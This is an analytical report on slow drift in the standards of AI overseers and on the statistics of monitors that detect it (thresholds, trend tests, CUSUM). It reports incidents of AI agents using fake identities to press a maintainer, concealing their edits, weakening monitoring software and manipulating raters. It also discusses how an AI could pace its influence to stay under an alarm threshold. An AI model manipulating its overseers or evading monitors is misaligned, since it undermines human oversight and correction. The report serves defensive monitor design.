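# Slow influence on AI overseers and the limits of drift monitoring

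## Slow influence on overseers and the threshold of a monitor

In work on AI safety, an overseer is a person or an AI model whose verdicts an organisation uses to approve, reject, rate or train an AI system. A verdict is a judgment on one case, such as approve or reject. Overseers include an engineer who signs off a coding agent's changes before they go live, a contractor who picks the better of two chatbot answers to produce training data, and a language model that scores thousands of transcripts a day because no team of people could read them all.

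Overseers read the AI system's outputs and arguments all day, and many work with its assistance. This exposure can change their standards. Suppose overseers would have approved 30 of a certain hundred requests in January and would approve 40 of the same hundred in December. Their standard has shifted by ten percentage points, a rate of drift of a little under one point a month. A monitor is a procedure that compares recent verdicts with a reference and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a threshold, but a shift could happen so slowly that the alarm never sounds.

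### Why a shift matters more than a wrong verdict

A shift in a reviewer's standard biases every borderline case in the same direction, whereas a single wrong verdict affects one case and a colleague can reverse it. A second opinion does little to correct a shifted standard if the second reviewer has had the same exposure.

The larger problem is that developers commonly use human feedback to train models towards the outputs that raters approve, and rely on reviewers' findings to decide whether a model is fit for release. If raters have grown lenient about, say, unsupported confident claims, the next model learns from their lenient ratings. Reviewers with the same standard then examine that model, and no verdict will look wrong to anyone who shares the standard.

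Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how the process could reinforce itself. An alert overseer scrutinises an agent's plan and may withhold approval, while a tired one accepts any rationale that reads fluently. If the developer counts approvals from both as successes, training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make scrutiny less likely next time. Mitchell and her colleagues call this a potential loop and infer it from evidence on its separate links. Experienced developers, for example, tend to take a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. This evidence makes the loop plausible but doesn't show how fast it would run, which is what a monitor's designer most needs to know.

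### Influence with and without intent

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, described the underlying problem in 2018, though he was writing about human values in general, not overseers. He began with the observation that machine-learning systems become unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, and that an adversary can search for inputs that make them fail. He saw no reason to expect human judgment to be free of these weaknesses.

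An AI system built to serve people could corrupt their values unintentionally, either by putting them in situations too novel for their values to handle or by making a wrong but extremely persuasive argument while sincerely trying to help. AI systems that serve somebody else's interests could corrupt people's values on purpose.

Dai also claimed that manipulating people is easier than defending them against manipulation. A manipulator has a clear objective and can easily check whether the target has been persuaded, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a comparably simple test for that. Cutting people off from all outside contact would protect them, but it would also block useful information.

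One early objection was that people can reason slowly and explicitly, and so can notice when a case lies outside their competence. This gives them some protection against a strange case, but much less against a slow shift, because each new case looks like the ones just before it.

A monitor avoids part of Dai's asymmetry because its operator can count changes in verdicts on comparable cases without deciding whether any argument was manipulative. However, the count does not show why the verdicts changed.

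An AI system can influence people without intending to, simply because they use it. Mitchell and colleagues review decades of research on automation and describe several ways this happens. People accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong, stop paying close attention to what they approve when prompts keep coming, and lose the skills they would need to catch a mistake. AI overseers can drift too. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes agents with long-term memory that deviate gradually over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites simulations in which significant divergence appeared at about 1,000 interactions, a figure it treats as accurate only to an order of magnitude. This kind of drift requires memories carried from case to case, so it doesn't affect an AI judge that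 starts every case from the same weights and instructions.

Deliberate influence is a stronger hypothesis, since it requires a system that has some reason to change its overseers' standards and goes slowly because it can tell that someone would notice a faster change. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of behaviours to test for, includes a model that builds trust and manipulates decision-makers into relaxing safety constraints, often over extended interactions. Its inclusion is a reason to test for this behaviour but isn't evidence that it occurs.

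However, there is evidence for some of the ingredients of slow influence. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being evaluated, a caveat they apply to their own simulated cases. Christiano (2026), who helped to invent training from human feedback, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that present training methods produce models that want high scores and sometimes manipulate people to get them. He also argues that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, training a model against a monitor's alarms could select for influence that doesn't trigger them.

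The two sources are not perfectly distinct. In a thought experiment that Stuart Armstrong co-wrote, a company rewards an AI system for the number of news stories that people label "unbiased", and counts the labels over a month or so to stop the system being short-sighted. The system's best plan is then to manipulate the labellers gradually. Nobody in this story is watching for manipulation, and the influence is slow because the reward is based on a long period.

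A monitor raises the same alarm for the same verdicts, whatever caused the overseer's drift. But the cause affects what the designer may assume, because fatigue has no tendency to settle just below an alarm threshold, whereas an AI system that could infer the threshold might keep the drift there.

### No documented case of paced influence

A limited search of public reports up to 5 December 2026 found no documented case of an AI system deliberately pacing its influence on its overseers.

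The closest example is in *Incident Report* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

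So an AI system has put sustained pressure on a human reviewer without being told to, and has concealed its actions when suspicion arose. But it sought only one approval, within days. Nothing in the account suggests that it tried to change what the maintainer would accept in general, or to stay under a monitor's threshold while doing so. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes an October case that resembles slow influence even less, because the two OpenAI agents acted abruptly and targeted the monitoring software rather than people's judgment.

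The absence of recorded cases of slow influence is somewhat reassuring. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning traces. A system that planned to wear down its overseers would probably leave traces as well. But the incidents Rein has in mind include attacks on other companies, which give investigators a clear place to start. Persuasion paced over many messages would be harder to find, because each message would look like ordinary help.

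Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, distinguish persuasion that works in a few interactions from persuasion that needs many interactions over a long period, and leave long-running studies of the gradual kind to future work. They expect frontier models to have an extremely low default propensity to manipulate. They asked eight researchers to judge five scenarios in which a misaligned AI system persuades someone to weaken human control, such as a security analyst who suppresses important alerts. On average, the researchers thought such a system would raise the chance of the bad decision by about 20 to 30 percentage points, though they disagreed widely. Those who found the scenarios less realistic pointed to the difficulty of coordinating many copies of a model over a long time and of evading persuasion monitors, although the latter is a reason for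 optimism only where a working monitor exists.

On present evidence, then, unintended drift is what a monitor is most likely to meet, and deliberate pacing is a possibility to design for.

### What a threshold can and cannot catch

The discussion below uses an invented example in which overseers approve 30% of a certain class of borderline requests. Each month, the organisation places 400 hidden audit items among their ordinary work, which the overseers cannot tell from other cases. It keeps the sets equally difficult from month to month.

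Approvals of ordinary work would be a poorer measure, because they can also rise when the agent improves. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether overseers disagree with an agent less often over time, but a decline could mean either that the overseers have become acquiescent or that the agent has become better. Keeping the cases comparable would largely rule out improvement in the agent as the explanation.

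The monitor compares recent verdicts with earlier ones, which form its reference baseline. A fixed baseline never changes, while a rolling one moves forward in time. In the example, the baseline is fixed for now at 30%, and the organisation knows that figure exactly.

If overseers approve 30% of audit items and their standards don't change, 400 items a month should produce about 120 approvals. The actual count might be 113 one month and 129 the next, because the cases and the overseers' moods vary. The standard error measures the usual size of this chance variation in the approval rate. For an approval rate p and n independent verdicts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.3 × 0.7/400) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. Because it shrinks with the square root of the number of verdicts, halving it would take four times as many audit items, or 1,600 a month.

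The organisation sets its threshold at three standard errors, or 6.9 points, so the monitor raises an alarm at 148 or more approvals, or at 92 or fewer. It has a lower limit because exposure can make overseers stricter as well as laxer. Levy and colleagues point out that specious arguments may leave an overseer more attentive and less trusting.

A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed. With this threshold, chance alone produces one in about 0.27% of months, so the false-alarm interval is roughly 370 months, or 31 years. But an organisation may monitor many classes of request, and with fifty of them it would investigate a false alarm about every seven months.

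Power is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when a shift of a given size has occurred. If the overseers' standard has moved by two points, to 32%, the chance of an alarm in any one month is about 2%, rising to about 50% for a shift of seven points. The smallest detectable shift depends on the power the designer requires. At 80% power, a common choice, it is 8.9 points for a single month's verdicts.

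Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | Distance from 30% | Average time between false alarms | Smallest shift found with 80% power in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 4.6 points | 22 months | 6.6 points |
| 3 standard errors | 6.9 points | 31 years | 8.9 points |
| 4 standard errors | 9.2 points | over 1,000 years | 11.2 points |

The last column is above zero in every row, and no other threshold would bring it to zero. To keep false alarms rare, the designer must set the threshold beyond most of the shifts that chance produces, so the monitor also misses real shifts of that size. Collecting more verdicts shrinks the range of shifts it misses but cannot eliminate it. A designer should therefore decide how large a shift would do harm before choosing the threshold and the number of audit items. A monitor with an acceptably long interval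 between false alarms can still be useless if its smallest detectable shift is larger than the organisation can tolerate.

These calculations assume that standards change only when the AI system changes them. Real standards also change with new staff, new policies and changes in the work. An alarm set off by this background drift is correct in the statistical sense, because standards did change, even though the monitor was built to detect changes caused by the AI system.

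If exposure to the AI system raises the approval rate by 0.5 percentage points a month, then after two years overseers will approve 42% of the kind of requests they once approved 30% of the time. With 10,000 such requests a month, they will grant 50 extra approvals in the first month, 1,200 in the twenty-fourth, and 15,000 over the two years.

One month's step is about a fifth of a standard error, too small for any monitor with 400 verdicts to detect, but the two-year total is more than five standard errors. If slowness alone can hide a shift, a slow enough influence could move overseers any distance without triggering an alarm. If only smallness can hide it, moving slowly delays detection until the total grows large enough.

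## How fast judgments move, with and without AI influence

The drift of half a point a month in the example above is invented. To replace it with a measured rate, a designer would want studies in which the same people judge the same cases at several points in time. Most available studies measure people only twice, which shows how much their judgments changed but not whether the change was gradual or sudden. Others take place in a single session, where change is most naturally measured per case judged, and that is little help in estimating change per month.

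### Drift in experts' ratings of an unchanged idea

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) comes close to measuring background drift. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas on each of two occasions, a median of 23 days apart. An AI system had generated six of the ideas, and the seventh was a human-written control from a recent paper in the rater's own field. The control was the same both times, and the raters didn't know it would come back.

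The average rating of the control idea, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.44 points higher on the second occasion. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the data are consistent with both no change and a rise of a full point. The rise was between 0.31 and 0.48 points when outliers were removed in different ways, and it was statistically significant with some methods but not others.

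Individual raters were very noisy. Their test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. A single rater's score would have to move by 4.4 points, nearly half the scale, before Zhang and colleagues could say with 95% confidence that the rater's opinion had changed. An average over many raters is much steadier, so a monitor should pool verdicts before checking for a shift.

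But 63 raters were still too few. The effect size (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes) was 0.198. To detect an effect of that size with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.198² ≈ 200 raters. With 63, its power is about 35%, so it would miss a real drift of this size roughly two times in three. The lack of a significant result is therefore poor evidence that experts' standards are stable.

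We can roughly estimate how such a drift would affect a monitor that counts approvals. The reported reliability and measurement error imply that scores for the control idea had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a rise of 0.44 is about 0.18 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve and overseers approve anything above a fixed cut-off that 30% of cases initially clear, the rise would increase the approval rate to about 36.5%, with a range of about 28% to 45% across the confidence interval. The monitor in the example has a threshold of 6.9 percentage points, so background drift over a few weeks could account for most of the change needed to trigger an alarm. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for many kinds of oversight, because the value of an early research idea is unusually subjective. Overseers who apply a written policy to familiar requests may well drift less.

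The 0.44-point rise shouldn't be treated as a steady rate. Over 23 days, it works out to seven points a year on a ten-point scale, which couldn't continue. Steady drift should also have moved scores more among raters who waited longer, but the length of the gap had no significant effect. This was a weak test, since most gaps were between 9 and 35 days. One explanation Zhang and colleagues consider is that raters had become familiar with the scoring criteria by the second occasion, which would produce a single step and no further drift.

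They also suggest that seeing AI-generated ideas may have changed what the raters considered ordinary quality. If so, the study doesn't measure how judgments drift without AI influence.

The raters' scores changed, but their priorities, such as how much originality counted compared with feasibility, stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues used the first round of ratings to tune the system that picked ideas for the second round. The tuned system appeared to pick better ideas, but the gain disappeared once they corrected for the change in the score of the control idea, which was itself unchanged. Without that control, they could have mistaken a change in the raters' scoring for an improvement in the system.

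### Slow change and sudden change

People might accept a slow decline in the quality of what they review but reject the same decline if it came suddenly. The most direct test of this idea has not held up.

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) paid 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in pictured jars. Every jar held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, the estimates climbed by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds, and the gradual group approved 52% of them while the sudden group approved 24%. In a second experiment, with 74 people, the approval rates were 43% and 12%. Those participants then made their own estimates, which averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the sudden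 group. The published results suggested that gradual inflation had changed people's beliefs, but much less than their approvals.

Bazerman no longer stands by the paper, and a designer shouldn't use the 28-point difference for anything. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from, he says he took part in a direct replication of a representative study, which didn't confirm the original results. He also says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and that he never had access to the raw data.

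The design also has a weakness that a future test should avoid. By the time the estimates reached $14, the gradual group had judged nine inflated estimates and the sudden group had judged none. Any difference between the groups could come entirely from the number of inflated estimates people had seen, rather than from how quickly the inflation rose. The published figures give some support to this explanation, since approvals in the sudden group rose from 3% to 37% over six rounds while the level of inflation stayed constant.

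Studies of people's own misconduct conflict on whether gradual or sudden opportunities lead to more of it. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which people cheated at double the rate when opportunities to cheat started small and grew. PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017) reports four studies in which people were more likely to pay a bribe when the opportunity came suddenly. We can't infer much from either result about reviewers, since they judge somebody else's work and usually gain nothing from the violation.

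Nobody has yet shown convincingly that influence is more likely to escape reviewers' notice when it is slow. A slow shift may still be hard for a monitor to detect, but that depends on the number of verdicts and the monitor's threshold, not on what the overseers notice.

### When bad cases become rare

Standards can also move because the mix of cases changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging in colour from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began to make blue ones rarer for some participants. By the end, these participants were calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Participants who saw a constant mix didn't change their judgments.

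The same thing happened when participants reviewed 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In the dot task, the effect persisted even when participants were warned that blue dots would become rarer or were paid to stay consistent. It appeared whether blue dots became rare gradually or abruptly, and it reversed when blue dots became more common.

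For an overseer, this would mean becoming stricter as an AI system improves and more lenient as it gets worse. The second case is more worrying because the overseer would be lenient just when the outputs are bad. Both shifts could happen without the AI system persuading anyone.

However, the direction of the shift depends on whether people learn the right answers. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, analysed data from 51 people who each judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without it. The share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. People then called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as in the earlier study, but fewer with it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, whereas people with feedback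 see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about saying "blue". They preregistered the experiment, though Levari's involvement means it isn't a fully independent replication.

The widening looks weaker in practical tasks. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying blast cells, a sign of blood cancer. When targets were rare and people had feedback, they became less willing to report one. Taking the feedback away removed that tendency but didn't reliably reverse it. The cell experiments, reported in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found the same pattern in experts and novices. Caruso and colleagues note that in visual search more generally, making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30%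 or 40%.

If an organisation tells reviewers how their past decisions turned out, they may therefore miss a larger share of the bad outputs once these become rare. Without that feedback, reviewers may become slightly stricter or not change at all.

These shifts are fast when measured in cases. Lyu and colleagues found a shift within the 400 judgments that followed the change in the mix. A reviewer who handles 100 cases a day makes that many judgments in four days, so a shift at that pace would look like a step on a monthly chart. The finding doesn't establish a monthly rate, though, because participants judged the cases in a short experiment, and the results don't show whether the new standard would last overnight.

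### Repeated contact with an AI system

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied AI influence directly. In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy. They were slightly biased towards "sad", and an AI system trained on their answers learned a stronger bias. New participants who interacted with the system became more biased over successive rounds, and more so than people who interacted with other people. This is evidence that repeated exposure can gradually shift judgments without any intent to persuade. The study covers only the length of an experiment, so it gives no monthly rate either.

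Accounts from regular users suggest that one way longer exposure to AI might affect judgment is by leading people to stop checking its work. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use generative AI. One described checking its work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that a citation to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it".

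If that is typical, drift won't follow a straight line. Overseers would check less during a run of good outputs and more again after a visible failure, and the average over a year would depend heavily on how often failures come to light. Dissanayake and colleagues leave open how long the renewed checking lasts. They then ran a controlled study in which 36 people programmed with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed defects that made the automatic checks fail, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they did. So an overseer's sense of being careful is a poor substitute for measuring verdicts.

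Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and let them look for evidence online. The participants became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. But the study only compared confidence before and after a single task, and a rise in confidence may not change a person's verdict.

The best evidence of change over months comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI aid. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

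The midpoints of the two periods are three months apart, so a fall of six points is two points a month. But this assumes a steady decline, and the same two averages would result if detection had dropped in the first week and then stayed level. The study was also observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the fall. A doctor who misses an adenoma may also have looked less carefully or lost some skill without changing their standard for what counts as one.

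A monitor of verdicts would register all of these as a shift. Suppose the overseers in the example became stricter and their approval rate fell from 30% to 24%. With 400 audit items, the monitor would have about a one-in-three chance of raising an alarm in any given month.

### Whether small effects add up

The total shift depends on how long each effect lasts as well as on its size. Suppose that each month of exposure adds a points to the shift, and that a fraction r of the existing shift survives from one month to the next. The shift after month t is then

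s(t) = r × s(t − 1) + a,

which levels off at a/(1 − r) if r is below 1.

If a is half a point and nothing fades, the shift reaches 12 points after two years, as in the earlier example. If 90% of the shift survives each month, it reaches 4.6 points after two years and never exceeds 5. If 80% survives, it never exceeds 2.5. So when an influence fades even moderately, time alone can't make the shift arbitrarily large. A larger shift requires a stronger push each month, which makes the monthly change easier to see.

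Real influence might not fade as smoothly as it does in this simple model. For instance, an overseer who approves a doubtful case may later cite it as a precedent, which would keep r close to 1. The experiments above don't measure r for overseers, so until there is evidence that shifts fade, a cautious designer should plan for them to last.

### AI overseers

An AI judge without memory doesn't drift from case to case, but its standard can change when a developer retrains it, replaces it with a newer version or rewrites its instructions. The overseen system could influence the standard only through those changes, for example if the training data contains the system's outputs or the verdicts of people who have worked with it.

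An AI overseer's judgments move in steps, one with each update, so the yearly shift is the average step multiplied by the number of updates that year. Twelve monthly updates that each add one point make a shift of 12 points. A human overseer can't go back to judging exactly as they once did, but an operator who keeps the old version of an AI overseer can run both versions on the same cases and measure each step directly.

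By contrast, a judge that has long-term memory and scores thousands of transcripts a day would pass the rough figure of 1,000 interactions, mentioned earlier, in less than a day. A monthly comparison might therefore show only the end state.

Upgrading the overseen system can also change verdicts while the judge stays the same. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and others in which an AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

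### Measuring a local rate

Since none of these studies supplies a dependable monthly rate, an organisation will have to estimate its own. Two measurements aren't enough to tell a step from a trend. With one measurement a month for m months, and a steady trend, the standard error of the estimated rate is

σ/√(m(m² − 1)/12),

where σ is the standard error of a single month's approval rate. In the example σ is 2.3 points. The standard error of the rate is then 0.55 points a month after six months, 0.19 after a year and 0.07 after two years.

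The organisation would need about 13 monthly measurements to detect a drift of half a point a month with 80% power at the 5% significance level. By then the overseers' standard would have moved by six points. Detection would take longer if staff changes or busy periods affected all of a month's verdicts together. The organisation also couldn't separate any effect of the AI system from background drift unless it had judges who weren't exposed to the system for comparison.

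The measured effects and the rates they support are as follows:

| Source | Effect | Duration | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Rating of an unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10 (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01) | Two ratings, median 23 days apart | None: two measurements, and no clear effect of the gap's length |
| Gino and Bazerman | 52% approvals after gradual inflation, 24% after sudden inflation | One session | None: a replication failed |
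| Levari and colleagues | Wider concept of a problem as its instances became rare | Up to 1,000 judgments | None per month |
| Lyu and colleagues | Wider concept without feedback, narrower with it | 400 judgments after the change | None per month |
| Glickman and Sharot | Growing bias after contact with a biased AI system | Successive rounds of an experiment | None per month |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Interviewees reported less checking after repeated success | Not measured | None |
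| Recchia and colleagues | More confidence in AI answers, including wrong ones | One piece of research | None: a one-off effect |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Unaided detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Three months before and three months after | About 2 points a month, only if the decline was steady |
| Survey of agent security | Significant divergence in agents with memory | About 1,000 interactions, to an order of magnitude | Depends on the number of cases a day |

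## How much shift a monitor with a fixed reference can miss

An organisation that has no dependable estimate of the drift rate needs to know how its monitor would perform at any rate, including very slow ones. The monitor in the running example has a threshold of 6.9 points. Overseers take about 14 months to shift that far at half a point a month, and more than eleven years at a twentieth of a point a month.

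That monitor ignores every month but the latest, yet six months that are each two points above the baseline are much stronger evidence of a shift than one such month. The calculation below therefore combines all the months since the baseline. It assumes that the organisation knows the baseline exactly and never updates it, and that chance errors in different months are independent. With an uncertain or rolling baseline, or errors that persist from month to month, the monitor would take longer to detect a shift than calculated here.

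### Drift that continues

Suppose the overseers' standard drifts by d every month, starting in the first month. The monitor collects n verdicts a month, and s is the standard deviation of a single verdict. When overseers approve 30% of cases, s is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.458, or 45.8 percentage points. In month t, the approval rate exceeds the baseline by d × t on average, with a standard error of s/√n.

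Later months contain more of the shift, so they should count for more. For a steady drift, the best weight is simply the number of the month. The monitor multiplies the first month's excess by 1, the second month's by 2 and so on, and adds up the results over T months. The expected total is

d × (1² + 2² + … + T²).

The chance errors add up too, but they partly cancel because they are independent. Their variances add, so the total has a standard deviation of

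(s/√n) × √(1² + 2² + … + T²).

The trend statistic is the total divided by this standard deviation. The sum of the first T squares is roughly T³/3, so the expected value of the trend statistic is

d × √(nT³/3) / s.

Time is cubed because each extra month adds verdicts, and the shift that month is larger, and so easier to detect, than in any earlier month.

The monitor raises an alarm when the trend statistic passes a level z, which is 3 in the example. Setting the expected value equal to z gives the time this takes and the size of the shift by then:

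T = (3z²s²/(nd²))^(1/3)

shift = d × T = (3z²s²d/n)^(1/3).

With 400 verdicts a month and a drift of half a percentage point a month, T³ = 3 × 9 × 0.21/(400 × 0.005²) = 567, so the statistic reaches the alarm level after about 8 months, when the shift is 4.1 points. At 0.05 points a month, it takes about 38 months, but the shift is then only 1.9 points.

In general, a drift that is ten times slower lasts 4.6 times as long before the monitor detects it, and produces less than half as much shift. So slowness alone can't hide an unlimited shift from a monitor with a fixed, known baseline.

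These times are for 50% power. Chance moves the trend statistic up or down by about one unit, so when its expected value is exactly 3, it is below 3 half the time. To have a 90% chance of an alarm at a given check, the expected value must be 3 + 1.28 = 4.28, which takes 27% longer and lets the shift grow 27% larger:

| Drift per month | Time to 50% power | Shift by then | Time to 90% power | Shift by then |
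|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 months | 5.2 points | 7 months | 6.6 points |
| 0.5 points | 8 months | 4.1 points | 10 months | 5.2 points |
| 0.1 points | 24 months | 2.4 points | 31 months | 3.1 points |
| 0.05 points | 38 months | 1.9 points | 49 months | 2.4 points |
| 0.01 points | 9 years | 1.1 points | 12 years | 1.4 points |

The earlier estimate of 13 months for a drift of half a point was longer mainly because it assumed that the organisation also had to estimate its starting point, which adds several months of monitoring.

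The alarm level has only a moderate effect on how much shift the monitor can miss. For a drift of half a point a month, raising the level from 2 to 3 to 4 increases the shift at 90% power from 4.4 to 5.2 to 6.0 points, while the chance of a false alarm at a single check falls from 4.6% to 0.27% to 0.006%. The organisation would need eight times as many audit items, or 3,200 a month, to halve the shift at which the monitor finds a given drift.

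Checking the statistic every month makes a false alarm more likely than checking it once. With an alarm level of 3, the probability of at least one false alarm in two years is at most 24 × 0.27%, or about 6.5%. The actual probability is somewhat lower because successive checks share most of their data.

A slower drift can do more total harm before the monitor detects it, even though the monitor finds it at a smaller shift. If overseers handle N requests a month, a steady drift of d a month produces about N × d × T²/2 extra approvals by month T. With 10,000 requests a month, a drift of 0.5 points a month produces about 1,700 extra approvals by the time the monitor has an even chance of finding it, and a drift of 0.05 points produces about 3,700. The slower drift does less harm each month but continues for many more months. Slow drift therefore still matters to a designer who cares about the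 number of bad approvals rather than how lenient overseers have become.

### Influence that stops at a plateau

A drift can stop before the monitor detects it. The influence might fade as fast as it accumulates, or the overseers might settle into a new standard. An AI system trying to avoid an alarm might also stop influencing them.

Once the shift is constant, later months are no more informative than earlier ones, so the natural test uses the average approval rate over the whole period. Two years of monitoring yields 9,600 verdicts, and the standard error of their average is √(0.21/9,600), or 0.47 points. An average shift of about 1.4 points equals three standard errors, and the test again has a 50% chance of detecting a shift of that size. For a 90% chance, the average shift must be 2 points.

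The average includes the months when the shift was still growing. If overseers drifted steadily for a year and then held their new standard for another, their average shift would be a little over three quarters of their final shift. The final shift would therefore have to be about 1.8 points for the average to reach three standard errors.

A smaller plateau is much harder to detect, because the number of verdicts required is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. Detecting a plateau of half a point requires 9 × 0.21/0.005² = 75,600 verdicts, which would take almost 16 years to collect at 400 a month. To detect it in two years, the organisation would need 3,150 audit items a month, and about twice that for 90% power.

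The monitor effectively can't detect shifts below a certain size. With a perfect baseline and unlimited time, it would eventually find any plateau, but it won't find one of half a point over a period in which staff and policies stay recognisably the same. Whether this matters depends on the work. Fifty extra approvals a month might be trivial for a spelling correction tool but intolerable for a system that requests access to production servers.

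Fading influence sometimes leaves a shift large enough to detect. In the earlier example with 80% survival, the shift levels off at 2.5 points, and the shift in the average of all the verdicts would reach three standard errors after about 15 months.

### CUSUM

Both tests above use data from every month since monitoring began, but drift may begin much later, perhaps when the developer releases a more persuasive model. The earlier stable months then make the drift harder to detect. If overseers begin to drift by half a point a month after five stable years, the trend test takes 12 months instead of 8 to reach its alarm level, and the shift by then is 6 points. A simple average of all the verdicts takes 15 months, by which time the shift is 7.5 points.

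*A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (Knoth, Woodall and colleagues, 2021) reports that charts which average all the data since monitoring began are good at detecting a change that is present from the start, but "grossly under-performed" against later ones. It also criticises designers of new charts for usually testing them only against changes that begin on the first day, which hides the problem.

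A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids much of the dilution. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and it is now a standard tool in factory quality control. The monitor keeps a running tally of how far approvals exceed the baseline, subtracts a small allowance each month, and resets the tally to zero whenever it would become negative:

new tally = max(0, old tally + this month's approvals − expected approvals − allowance).

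The allowance makes the tally fall back when nothing has changed. The usual allowance is half the shift the monitor is meant to find. In the example, the baseline implies 120 approvals a month. To look for a shift of 2.5 points, or 10 approvals a month, the organisation sets the allowance at 5, so the tally rises only when overseers approve more than 125 items. The monitor raises an alarm when the tally exceeds 40. With a mirror-image tally to catch overseers who become stricter, this gives roughly one false alarm every 30 years, about the same as the original monitor.

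In the following invented run, the overseers' true approval rate rises from 30% to 32.5% at the start of month 3:

| Month | Approvals out of 400 | Approvals minus 125 | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | −12 | 0 |
| 2 | 129 | +4 | 4 |
| 3 | 122 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | 134 | +9 | 10 |
| 5 | 128 | +3 | 13 |
| 6 | 137 | +12 | 25 |
| 7 | 124 | −1 | 24 |
| 8 | 133 | +8 | 32 |
| 9 | 131 | +6 | 38 |
| 10 | 135 | +10 | 48 (alarm) |

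The tally crosses its threshold in month 10, although no month comes close to the 148 approvals that would have triggered the original monitor. On average, this CUSUM detects a constant shift of 2.5 points in about nine months, while the original monitor takes about three years.

The tally also gives a rough estimate of when the change began. Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance*, use the last month in which the tally was zero. In the run above that is month 1, which is one month too early but close enough for investigators to know which model releases or staff changes to look at.

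A CUSUM detects a steady drift almost as fast as the trend test, and it can be run without knowing when the drift began. If approvals rose with the drift and had no chance variation, the tally would cross its threshold after nine months for a drift of 0.5 points a month, when the shift would be 4.5 points. For a drift of 0.05 points a month, it would take 45 months, and the shift would be 2.3 points.

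Its allowance makes small shifts hard to detect. A constant shift of less than 1.25 points, or 5 approvals, doesn't push the tally upwards on average, so an alarm depends on a run of chance excesses. A one-point shift takes about four years to detect on average. A smaller allowance would catch small shifts sooner, but the organisation would have to raise the threshold to keep false alarms equally rare, and large shifts would then take longer to detect. Parakulum and Li warn that a wrong guess about the size of the change can substantially degrade detection. Their adaptive version estimates the shift from the observations since the last reset, so the designer only has to choose the smallest shift worth detecting. They set this minimum at a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be about 0.6 points for the example's monthly approval rates.

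### An adversary that knows the false-alarm interval

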